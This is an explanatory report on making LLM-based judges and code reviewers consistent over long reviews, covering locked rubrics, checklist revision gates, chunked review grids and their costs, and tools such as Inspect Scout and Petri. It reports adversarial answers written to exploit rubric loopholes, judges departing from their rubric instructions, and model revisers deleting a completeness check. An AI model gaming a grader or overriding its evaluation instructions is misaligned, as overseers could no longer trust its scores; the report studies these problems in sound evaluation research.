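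The reference test tracks only the average gap for each quality, so it can miss a change that affects a single topic, or one that makes some scores higher and others lower. It could also miss a judge that started giving every item the same score, if the average stayed the same. The human scores also have to remain valid, because the test can't distinguish a changed judge from an outdated standard. The reference items arrive separately, so the test can't detect a reviewer that stops applying check 3 halfway through a long diff.

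### Self-consistency and agreement with people

In Tiwari's comparison from September 2026, two small judge models gave stable but inaccurate scores to 300 answers by GPT-2, a very weak model. The questions covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people also scored each answer, and their scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two people. Disagreement among the people therefore can't explain why the judge models agreed with them so little.

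| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three calls | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Correlation with people, factual questions | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Correlation with people, mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |

LLaMA repeated its own scores more often than Qwen did, so a team that chose its judge by consistency would have picked LLaMA. But LLaMA's scores were further from the human scores, and on mathematics the two were almost unrelated.

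Each category had only 60 answers, so the separate correlations are imprecise. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with the human scores, so comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed how far they were from the human scores.

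## Do fixed rubrics and checklists keep judgments steady?

Fixed rubrics seem to make an LLM reviewer's verdicts depend less on how the prompt is worded and which model applies it. Nobody appears to have tested whether they also keep a reviewer consistent through a long review. A fixed rubric also keeps any mistakes it contains. In an October 2026 experiment, one set of checks wrongly failed over 90% of correct reports, regardless of the format or the judge.

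### Four parts of a judgment

Suppose the web shop's rubric contains the criterion "The code handles customer input safely", scored from 1 to 5. One reviewer might give a file a 2 because of a single dangerous query, and another might give it a 4 because the rest is careful. The team could fix four parts of this judgment:

| Part | Loose version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The code handles customer input safely" | Does every database query keep customer input separate from the command? Does the code make customer text harmless before showing it on a page? Does it check every file name that comes from a customer? |
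| Meaning of a score | 1 to 5, where 5 is best | "No" if a single line breaks the rule, "yes" if none does |
| Evidence | None | The line number of every query, page output and file name examined |
| Combining rule | Overall impression | One "no" fails the file |

A file with one dangerous query and otherwise careful code now gets "no", "yes" and "yes", and fails. If two yeses out of three were enough, the same answers would pass it. A reviewer whose answers stay the same can therefore produce different verdicts when someone changes only the rule for combining the answers.

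The questions are also narrower than the criterion they replace. Code that writes a customer's password to a log file arguably violates the original criterion, but it passes all three questions.

### How RULERS locks a rubric

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a protocol called RULERS that fixes all four parts. They tested it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all of which are now old.

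First, a model converts the written rubric into a "bundle" containing the traits to score, 20 checklist items, a description of each score level, and rules for evidence. Software saves the bundle with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bundle. The judge then uses the same bundle for every text in the task.

Converting the same rubric again can produce a noticeably different checklist. When the researchers converted the rubric for news and forum summaries three times, the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking the checklist makes permanent whichever version the model happened to write.

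Next, software numbers the sentences and paragraphs of the text. The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies two quotations for each trait. In one example, a student urges readers to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The judge gave a 2 for using evidence from the source, citing the line "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs," but only a 1 for explaining how that evidence supports the argument.

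Software checks that the quoted words appear in the cited sentence, then adds up the marks for each trait. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10. That becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, because 4 is 60% of the way from the bottom to the top.

The last phase uses 200 texts with human scores. A regression combines the trait scores and a few other signals into one number, which a second step converts to a human score by matching percentiles. For example, a text whose number is higher than those of 80% of the 200 texts gets the human score at the 80th percentile. This step makes the scores spread out like human ones, so the close match Hong and colleagues found between the two distributions is weak evidence about individual verdicts.

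The quotation check catches invented evidence, but a real quotation may still not support the verdict. The check also does little about omissions, because a reviewer that overlooks a dangerous query has nothing to quote and can pass the file without breaking any rule. To prevent that, the team would have to require evidence for a pass as well, such as a list of every query the reviewer examined.

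### Where the improvement comes from

Hong and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement with human scores. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

They compared RULERS with several simpler methods. One asks for a single overall score. Another, CheckEval, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, turns each criterion into yes/no questions and combines the answers. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with and without the calibration on 200 human scores:

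| Texts | Overall score | CheckEval | Overall score, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.274 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Short descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of model and data set, but there it was the only method that used human scores. When every method was calibrated the same way, RULERS kept a large lead on the two sets of essays, but its lead over CheckEval on summaries and descriptions of data was within about one standard error.

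Even the calibrated comparison may favour RULERS on essays. In the worked example, its regression also uses the essay's length, while the other methods are calibrated on their final scores alone. People often give longer essays higher marks, so length could account for part of the lead.

The researchers also removed one part of RULERS at a time. Agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 without the locked bundle, by 0.02 to 0.05 without the quotations, and by 0.04 to 0.11 without the percentile matching. It fell in all twelve comparisons, but most of the drops were smaller than two standard errors, so individually they could be due to chance. On the argumentative essays, agreement stayed above 0.65 for all three reduced versions, far higher than for the calibrated overall score. Either the parts can largely substitute for each other, or most of the lead comes from something the reduced versions share,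 such as the regression.

The most relevant test of steadiness used three versions of each rubric: the original, one in reverse order, and a paraphrase. RULERS' agreement with people changed less across these versions than that of methods that use the rubric as written. But the test measured agreement with people, not the share of predictions that change, which is how Hong and colleagues define instability. The experiments with batches of items showed that overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

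Yes/no questions alone had mixed results. CheckEval agreed with people better than the overall score did in 9 of the 16 combinations and worse in 7, including all four for learners' essays. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) credits CheckEval with reducing variation between judges. These findings are compatible, because judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

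RULERS is also more expensive. It used about 4,800 tokens per argumentative essay, compared with 1,400 for an overall score and 1,250 for CheckEval.

### Hand-written and generated checks

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested how much a rubric's content matters. They invented twelve company cloud systems with planted security weaknesses and wrote 24 correct and 48 flawed reports about them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 judged the reports. A report passed only if it met every check.

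One of the researchers wrote six checks for each system, and Opus wrote twelve. Both sets caught every flawed report, but they treated the correct ones very differently. With Sonnet as the judge, these shares of the correct reports passed:

| Checks | As yes/no questions | As one paragraph | Each scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve generated | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

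Changing the judge model made little difference. When the checks were asked as yes/no questions, the hand-written ones passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports across the three judge models, and the generated ones passed 0% to 4.2%. The generated checks failed nearly all correct reports because they required things the task did not, such as advice on how to repair a weakness.

The comparison favored the researcher, who had planted the weaknesses and knew what a correct report needed, while Opus had only a description of each system. Opus also had to write exactly twelve checks, but even its four most important ones passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

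The judges diverged when the rubric didn't define what each score meant. On a general scale from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Sunkavalli found that versions of Claude differed similarly in how severely they scored essays on scales. A team whose provider may replace the model therefore has some reason to prefer specific yes/no checks to a general scale. But all three judges came from one company, and models from different companies may differ more.

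The rule for combining the checks also mattered, because small error rates add up when a report has to pass every check. In a later part of the study, an earlier draft of the generated checks passed 5.6% of correct reports when one "no" was enough to fail a report, and 69.4% when it took two. However, the looser rule also passes flawed reports that only one check catches.

Asgari and colleagues found the same effect in answers that people had labelled as faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 81% of these answers without a checklist, but 41% with ten generated checks. When the same ten checks were written as a single paragraph and Sonnet gave one verdict, it passed 75%. Several checks forbade light inferences that the human labellers had accepted.

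A team could miss this problem if it measured only accuracy on a test set where most reports contain planted faults. The generated draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports, so its accuracy would be 89% on a set with 90% flawed reports, even though it failed nearly every report.

### When a model revises the rubric

Teams often ask a model to improve a rubric. Asgari and colleagues had each of the three Claude models revise the checks over four rounds to fix ambiguities and gaps, without showing it any human verdicts.

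The researchers started from two rubrics, a hand-written set and a "label-taught" set. Opus had produced the label-taught set by revising its generated draft after it was given 36 reports labelled pass or fail. That single revision raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to over 80%. It also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. To test this question, the researchers judged some reports against a longer description of each system, which the rubrics' writers and revisers never saw. Each longer description included one more real weakness, and reports that omitted it should fail.

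| Reviser | Hand-written set: correct reports passed | Label-taught set: unexpected omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |

The hand-written set became too strict, mainly because the models added requirements for repair advice, while the label-taught set became too lenient about omissions. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every system, describing it in one note as "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of expected items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question. Asgari and colleagues conclude that each model moves a rubric towards its own standard for a good report.

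The prompt included an instruction to look for flaws that no check would catch, which probably contributed to the added requirements. But the prompt doesn't explain why the models removed a question designed to catch such flaws.

On the answers with human labels, two rounds of unsupervised revision by Opus reversed most of the gain from the labelled examples. The share of faithful answers that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4% with the examples, then fell to 48.2% after the revisions. The security rubrics did not get worse when the models could only delete or merge checks. On a set of conversation summaries, however, merging checks lowered the share of correct summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, though a drop that small could be chance.

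### Deciding which edits to accept

To find out which checks were useful, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method averages over every order in which the checks could be added to an empty rubric. In each order, the first check that a report doesn't meet gets the credit for failing it. If the report fails k checks, each of them comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each gets 1/k of the credit.

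A check's share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. If check 3 alone fails a dangerous file, it gets a full point of credit and a unique catch, meaning the file would pass without that check. If two checks fail the file, each gets half a point, and the file would still fail if the team deleted either one.

The models had mostly deleted the wrong checks. Of 186 deleted checks, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

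The researchers then tried four gates, which are rules that accept or reject a proposed revision:

| Gate | What it blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A whole revision that does noticeably worse on labelled reports | Rejected every round in 9 of 10 series, but once let the correct reports passed fall from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Provenance | Changes to checks from people or labels, and new checks that fail over half of all reports | Kept catching every omission, but in one series passed only 83.3% of correct reports |
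| Shapley | Deletions that lose a unique catch, and new checks with any blame | Limited strictness, but caught only 25% to 50% of omissions |
| Shapley and provenance | Anything that either of these two gates blocks | Stayed within 5 points of the starting quality in 9 of 10 series |

The Shapley gate did not protect the open question because each system had only one labelled report with an unexpected omission. When that report was being judged, the test withheld its label, which left no evidence that the question was useful. Freezing the checks that came from people or labels solved this problem.

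The combined gate prevented most of the damage, but it rarely made a rubric better. On the security reports, a team that never revised its rubric would have done about as well. In one series with faithful answers, the Shapley gate alone produced a better rubric, which passed 85.7% of faithful answers, up from 71.4%, and caught slightly more unfaithful ones. Labelled examples led to improvement more reliably than repeated revision did.

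### The case for changing a rubric

The hand-written checks that worked well on planted flaws caught none of the unexpected omissions. Applying the checks more consistently would not have helped, because nobody had anticipated those omissions when writing them. A rubric that is never revised will keep missing the flaws its writers did not anticipate.

People may also discover what they want only when they start judging. Asgari and colleagues describe a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that aligns automated checks with human grades, in which users' criteria shifted as they graded. The EvalGen researchers called this "criteria drift". The standard itself changes, which can happen even if the reviewer applies the old one perfectly. If the web shop's developers notice in file 20 that passwords are being logged, they should add a check for it, even though this makes the review less uniform.

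Disagreement between models and people can point to checklist items that need work. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. The checklist covers how well researchers report a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. The models almost always agreed with a human expert on some items, but on one item they agreed only about 10% of the time.

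Many disagreements came from items that required complete reporting. One item was whether a study gave the number of cases per group for all the statistical models it had tested. The LLMs often answered "yes" after finding the numbers for only some of the models, while the expert answered "no". The researchers split this item into one question about the final model and another about all models. They also reworded several items and dropped four.

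Agreement among the five models and the expert, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Part of the rise may come from dropping items on which the models did badly. It also isn't clear that those items were flawed. "For all models tested" is a fairly plain requirement, and an LLM that stops after finding one example has failed to apply it. One dropped item was whether the authors had plotted the results for every model, so the new checklist no longer covers that requirement.

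Better agreement on individual items didn't always bring a model's ranking of the studies closer to the expert's. GPT-5 mini's agreement with the expert on items rose from 0.52 to 0.73 (Cohen's kappa), but the correlation between their rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The other four models' rankings moved closer to the expert's.

### Versions and earlier verdicts

One answer to this dilemma is to allow revisions, number each version, and judge earlier items again. Numbering is easy, and a hash like the one in RULERS does it automatically. Numbering identifies which verdicts used the same standard, but it doesn't make verdicts from different versions comparable.

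Converting old verdicts isn't always possible either. When the item about cases per group was split into one question about all models and another about the final model, an old "yes" meant "yes" to both, but an old "no" answered only the question about all models. van der Kuil and colleagues mapped their old human verdicts onto the new checklist instead of collecting new ones, and they suspect that this caused some of the remaining disagreement.

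Judging again solves that problem, and a team that has stored the answer to every check doesn't have to repeat them all. It can delete a check or change the combining rule without any new calls, and only new or reworded checks need new answers. Asgari and colleagues used stored answers to estimate the effect of their gates. When they graded four of the resulting rubrics from scratch, the results differed from the estimates by at most 4.2 percentage points.

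Repeating only the affected checks also avoids random changes to borderline answers on the other checks. The team still has to confirm that the model hasn't changed in the meantime, for example with a reference set. If students have already received marks, it may be fairer to finish the current round under the old version.

None of these studies compared teams that rejudged earlier items with teams that only recorded versions of the standard. The argument for rejudging rests mostly on logic. If the standard changed after item 500, the first 500 verdicts measure something different from the later ones. A team still needs human verdicts to determine whether the new standard is better, because versioning can't show that.

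### Does agreement prove quality?

Judges often agree more when they use a fixed rubric, and it is easy to mistake that agreement for accuracy. Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72 on average.

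One text was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. All three judges scored it above 9 out of 10, although China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. When the researchers had each judge write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of the scores now reflected the ban.

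The researchers also varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The table gives the average correlation between judges for texts by two models:

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five qualities to score | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric (one pair of judges) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Song and colleagues conclude that a rubric's structure accounts for 62% of the agreement between judges, and they regard much of this agreement as an illusion. The 62% figure compares the averages of the first two rows, 0.24 and 0.62, and is based on texts by only two models.

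That interpretation goes too far. Judges with different rubrics measure different things, as when one examiner marks spelling and another marks argument, so we should expect them to agree less. A shared rubric is supposed to remove such differences. The study also has no human scores, so it can't show which set of judgments was more accurate. The tutoring example does support a narrower claim, that three judges can agree and all be wrong.

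*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tests how well rubrics resist deliberate attempts to exploit them. It audits general rubrics, meant for many different prompts, from six sources. The audit also checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges agree, and whether the rubric helps predict human preferences.

In the attacks, one model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which did not know the score, confirmed the violation. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

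| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had nearly the same agreement, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the fewest successful attacks, though its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average. Judges that follow the same wording can all accept the same loophole. The exact rates are uncertain because human annotators who checked the verifying model confirmed only 72.7% of the violations.

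Roy and colleagues also used the attacks to repair their rubrics. They accepted an edit only if it reduced successful attacks without lowering agreement on a development set. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 36%, and agreement barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. When they ignored agreement, the success rate fell to 30%, but agreement fell to 0.49. Agreement therefore worked better as a minimum requirement than as proof of quality.

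### Separate items and long reviews

None of these five studies measures whether judgments stay steady over a long review. RULERS, PReMISE and *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* compare scores for separate texts. Van der Kuil and colleagues used a separate model call for each checklist item, with up to ten relevant passages from the study under review.

Asgari and colleagues come closest, because their judge went through twelve reports in one prompt, but they don't separate the results for earlier and later reports in the prompt. They did test whether the answer to a check changed when the list of checks was shorter or longer. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of answers changed, compared with 0% to 3.2% when they repeated the same list. Adding a few checks therefore had little effect on the other answers, but the lists had no more than twelve checks and the reports were short.

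A rubric placed at the top of a forty-file diff is far from the last file. Fixing its wording keeps the team from changing the checks, but it doesn't stop the checks from losing influence on the reviewer as the context grows. Requiring the reviewer to answer every check for every file, with line numbers, might help more. Researchers could test this by planting the same violations early and late in a long diff and comparing results from a vague criterion, a fixed question, and a fixed question that requires evidence for each file.

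## How can a long review be organised so that every check is made?

The safest arrangement is probably for ordinary software to keep the list of checks and send the model one question at a time. Evidence supports several parts of this method, but nobody appears to have tested the whole method on a long review.

For the web shop, the team would divide the forty files into six parts and make a grid with a row for each of the twelve checks and a column for each part. Each of the 72 cells would get its own LLM call, and the review wouldn't be finished until every cell had an answer.

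| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Divide the material into parts | Tested on old models by Sovrano and colleagues, with higher recall and more false alarms |
| Apply each check to each part in a fresh context | Fresh contexts and single-criterion calls tested separately, mostly with good results |
| Require a quoted passage or an explicit "not found" | Quotations tested as one component of RULERS; "not found" inferred |
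| Record open issues outside the model's context | Tested only as part of PaperJury, together with other components |
| Make a separate pass for problems that span parts | Inferred from what models lose when someone divides the material |
| Combine the answers by a fixed rule | Asgari and colleagues measured how much the rule matters; the rule suggested here is inferred |

### Where to cut

Code is easy to split between files, but other documents are harder to divide. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for answering questions about long legal documents, which it cuts into pieces of equal size. A cut can fall in the middle of a key passage, and legal documents often have references between sections. Overlapping the pieces protects passages near a cut but doesn't help with references to distant sections.

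Inspect Scout, an open-source library for analysing transcripts of AI agents, splits a transcript only if it is too long for the model. According to the library's documentation (Meridian Labs, *Scanner Tools*), each segment may fill up to 80% of the model's available context. A model that accepts a million tokens would therefore get a 700,000-token transcript in one piece. This limit prevents rejected inputs, but a segment can still be too long for the model to read well. A team that wants shorter segments has to set a lower limit.

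The best part size is unknown and probably depends on the model and the check. The team could look for it by planting errors and comparing recall and false alarms at different sizes.

Each call may also need material from outside its part, such as a list of all the files. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Inspect Scout by default leaves out system messages, which often contain an agent's instructions. A reviewer checking whether the agent obeyed those instructions would need them in every call.

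### One answer for every cell

A bare "not found" doesn't show whether the model looked, so the team can allow three answers instead. For check 3 they would be:

- "Violation", with the line quoted
- "No violation", with the line number of every query examined
- "Nothing to check", if the part contains no queries.

Software can verify quotations, as in RULERS, and can also search the part under review for database calls. If it finds four where the model listed three, it can run the model again on that part. No study seems to have tested this second safeguard, which works only for checks where a simple search can find everything that needs examining.

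In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation METR and other bodies, advise asking the model for an explanation before a grade and requiring it to cite the relevant section. They report that models sometimes claim to see content that clearly isn't there, and that citations reduce such claims. They present their advice as current best practice and give no measurements.

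Inspect Scout's standard prompt follows the same pattern. It contains one question and a transcript with numbered messages, and the model has to explain its assessment, citing message numbers, before giving its answer on the last line. A March 2026 release by Meridian Labs (2026) added a "NONE" option for scans that sort a transcript into categories, so the model doesn't have to pick a category when none applies.

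Failed calls also leave gaps in the grid. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build business software, each judge call contains one rubric and only the evidence collected for it. If the call fails or software can't read the answer, the benchmark leaves that check out of the score. Suppose ten of twelve checks pass, one fails and one is left out. The score is 10 out of 11, or 91%, although nobody knows whether the twelfth check would have passed. This may be reasonable in a benchmark that averages many results, but a review should count as incomplete until the call succeeds.

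### What the grid costs

Suppose the document has 60,000 tokens. If each of twelve checks is made in a separate call, the model reads the document twelve times, for a total of 720,000 input tokens. Providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored, or cached. If cached text is a tenth of the normal price, the first call costs as much as 60,000 tokens at the normal price and each of the other eleven costs as much as 6,000, for a total equivalent to 126,000.

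With six parts of 10,000 tokens, each part costs 10,000 + 11 × 1,000 = 21,000, and six of them again cost 126,000.

| Review | Calls | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent | Text per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, all checks together | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Whole document, one check per call | 12 | 720,000 | 126,000 | 60,000 |
| Six parts, all checks together | 6 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
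| Six parts, one check per call | 72 | 720,000 | 126,000 | 10,000 |

In general, the input for k checks on L tokens costs as much as L × [1 + c(k − 1)] tokens at the normal price, where c is the price of cached text as a share of the normal price. This doesn't depend on the number of parts, so dividing the document gives each call less to read without raising the cost of input. If neighbouring parts overlap by 1,000 tokens, the total length rises to 65,000 tokens and the cost to the equivalent of 136,500.

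Xie and Alanwar report that cached text costs at most a tenth of the usual price with Anthropic's models, and with OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 on, but only if the repeated beginning of the prompt is long enough. The minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so parts of 3,000 tokens may be too short, though 10,000 is enough. The shared text has to come first, so the prompt must start with the part of the document and end with the check. This order may also help because it puts the check right beside the answer.

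These figures leave out the output, the checks themselves and the charge for storing text in the cache. With six parts, the grid produces 72 answers instead of 12. If each answer has 300 tokens and an output token costs as much as five input tokens, the 72 answers cost as much as 108,000 input tokens and the 12 cost as much as 18,000. With the answers included, dividing the document raises the total cost from 144,000 input tokens to 234,000, or by about 60%.

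Making every call three times to reduce random variation would triple the output cost. The input cost would rise less, from 126,000 to 270,000, because the additional calls also read cached text.

### Faults that no single part contains

The main drawback of dividing a review is that it can miss faults that are visible only when someone compares two distant passages. Suppose file 2 lets customers choose a display name and stores it with a safe query, but file 35 reads the name from the database and inserts it directly into another query. A customer could then choose a piece of database code as a name, and the second query could run it.

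File 2 passes check 3 because its own query is safe. In file 35, the name appears to come from the shop's own database, so a reviewer who has only that part can't tell that a customer wrote it. Both calls may reasonably answer "no violation". Neither repeating them nor applying any rule for combining their answers will reveal the fault.

Dividing a transcript can also mislead the reviewer. Dubois and colleagues used a model to find agents that refused to do a cybersecurity task. They decided against dividing the transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A segment with only the beginning would have looked like a full refusal.

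*ChunkRank* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this loss in question answering. It compared giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a whole document with giving it 256-token pieces and keeping the first non-empty answer. On two sets of simple questions, the pieces did about as well as the whole document, with 36% against 35% of answers exactly right on one set and 59% against 57% on the other. On questions that required evidence from several places, 34.6% of answers were correct with the pieces and 55.1% with the whole document. Pieces of 10,000 tokens would separate less of the evidence, so the loss in a code review would probably be smaller.

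A separate pass has to look for faults that span more than one part. Comparing every pair of parts is thorough but takes much more reading. Six parts of 10,000 tokens each form 15 pairs, so a single check would require reading 300,000 tokens, five times as many as one call with the whole document.

It is cheaper to send the whole document only for the checks that can involve more than one part. If three of the twelve checks do, the extra calls cost 60,000 + 2 × 6,000 = 72,000 tokens. The model may again miss things because the input is long, but it has only one question to answer in each call.

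The team could also ask the model to list certain facts from every part, such as where customer input enters, where the program stores it and which queries use stored values. A final call would compare the six short lists. In the example, the lists would include "file 2 stores the display name as typed" and "file 35 puts the display name into a query". This works only if the lists include the relevant facts, so someone has to anticipate the kind of fault.

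A third option is to let the reviewer search for further evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that do this from ordinary judges, which use only the work and the context supplied with it. A searching reviewer could start at the query in file 35 and trace where the display name comes from. But it also decides which files to open, so it could leave some unread. Search therefore suits tracing a suspicious value better than covering every file.

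### Reading everything, going step by step or halving the text

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of reading a long record, though on a narrower task than review. The study collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. A model had to name the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step at which a correction would have led to success. It either got the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

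The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the highest accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. The models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are old. The task is also hard for people, as the three experts who labelled the logs were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

If a model checks steps in order and stops at the first mistake it reports, a false alarm can end the search too early. A model that wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of reaching a mistake at step 30. A search that repeatedly halves the log cannot recover from a wrong decision. A 64-step log takes six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, the model finds the correct step in 26% of cases (0.8⁶).

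Both methods also look for only one mistake, but a reviewer has to find them all. A grid has neither problem, because a wrong answer in one cell doesn't stop the model from reading the next part. Nobody appears to have compared whole-document, divided and search-based review on the same material while measuring both recall and false alarms.

### Keeping the issue record

The issue record is a list that ordinary software keeps between rounds of review. Each entry contains the check, the quoted passage, the version of the code and a state, such as Open or Resolved. The model can propose a new state, but the software changes the entry only if the model's answer includes evidence, such as the repaired line. An issue therefore stays open even if one answer fails to mention it.

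A model with a stored list may still use entries that no longer apply. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models assist users over weeks or months of conversation, during which the users changed or withdrew some of what they had said. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models often relied on outdated information. Six systems with a separate memory did only marginally better, although all six used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, which may have limited their performance.

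The study's measure would also suit multi-round review, because it penalises outdated material as well as omissions:

score = P − λ(1 − F)

The score is P − λ × (1 − F), with negative scores counted as zero. P is the share of valid facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all tested facts that are outdated. Suppose six issues are open and four are repaired, and a reviewer reports all ten as open. Its recall on open issues is 100%, but its score is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.6.

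Showing the record to the model could also influence its new verdicts, as earlier scores did in the anchoring experiments. The team can avoid this by having the model fill in the grid without seeing the record, then using software to match the new findings to the old ones. To avoid losing open issues that have no match, a further call for each one can apply the same check to the current version of the passage, without mentioning that it failed before. No study has tested this arrangement.

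### Combining the answers

A document should fail a check if any part fails it. Inspect Scout offers this rule, called "any", alongside majority votes, averages and maximum scores. A majority vote would wrongly pass the document, because five clean parts would outvote the one with the dangerous query. Averaging has a similar effect. If one part scores 10 for severity and the other five score 1, the average is 2.5. Majority votes suit repeated calls about the same cell better.

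The disadvantage of "any" is that false alarms add up. If each call has a 5% chance of reporting a violation that isn't there, a clean document split into six parts fails a given check 26% of the time, and the full grid produces 3.6 false alarms on average. The team could send each reported passage, with the code around it, to a fresh call for confirmation. This takes few extra calls because it covers only the reported passages, but the fresh call may also reject a real fault.

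Inspect Scout can also have another model combine the answers. This is useful for summaries, but the combining model gets only the answers and explanations from each segment, so it can't connect two passages unless the relevant facts are in those explanations. This step also adds a judgment that may vary between calls.

### How existing tools judge long transcripts

Petri is a tool for finding harmful or deceptive behaviour in AI models. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, then a judge model scores the transcript, which is often tens of thousands of tokens long. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team now work on it together, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

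Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the original judge, which scored transcripts from 1 to 10 on 36 fixed qualities, called dimensions. The current version has 38. The judge first extracts important passages from the transcript, then uses them to write its summary and justify its scores. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details this way, but published no figures for the improvement.

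The dimensions can affect each other. Judges sometimes went against the rubric's instructions and marked a transcript as misaligned, apparently to draw attention to something else in it. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" gave them another place to report it and sometimes improved the main score. This observation is informal, but it may be a reason not to judge every criterion in isolation. A team that uses separate calls could add a field for other concerns and leave it out of the verdict.

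Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that Petri's current judge justifies each score above 1 and ties every claim to a numbered message. It doesn't have to justify a score of 1, which usually means that the behaviour is absent, so a person checking that score can't tell whether the judge looked for the behaviour throughout the transcript or overlooked it.

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, gives its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, a checklist for each task. Each finding must give the rule's identifier, a pass or fail, a severity, the number of an event in the record and the supporting evidence. Any failed finding, however minor, makes the judge's overall verdict a fail. Software could compare the identifiers with the checklist to find any rules the judge skipped.

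| Design | Text in one call | Criteria in one call | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Whole transcript | All dimensions | Message numbers for scores above 1 |
| Inspect Scout's standard scan | Whole transcript, or a segment if it is too long | One question | Message numbers in the explanation |
| *CXBench* | Record of the agent's actions | The task's checklist | Event number and evidence for each finding |
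| *SaaSBench* | Evidence collected for one check | One rubric | A brief explanation |

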